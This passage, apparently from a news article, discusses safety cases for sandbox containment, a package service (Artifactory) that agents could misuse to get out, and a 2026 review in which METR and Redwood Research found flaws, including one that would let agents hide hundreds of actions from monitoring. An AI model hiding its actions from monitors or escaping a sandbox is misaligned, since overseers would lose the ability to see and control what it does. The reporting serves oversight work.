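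OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for containment would have to list every route out of the sandbox and give evidence that each is closed. For Artifactory, it would have had to cover both the package downloads the service was meant to provide and what an agent could do by misusing it.

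A model's developer is poorly placed to judge such a case alone. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two groups had not verified the fixes.
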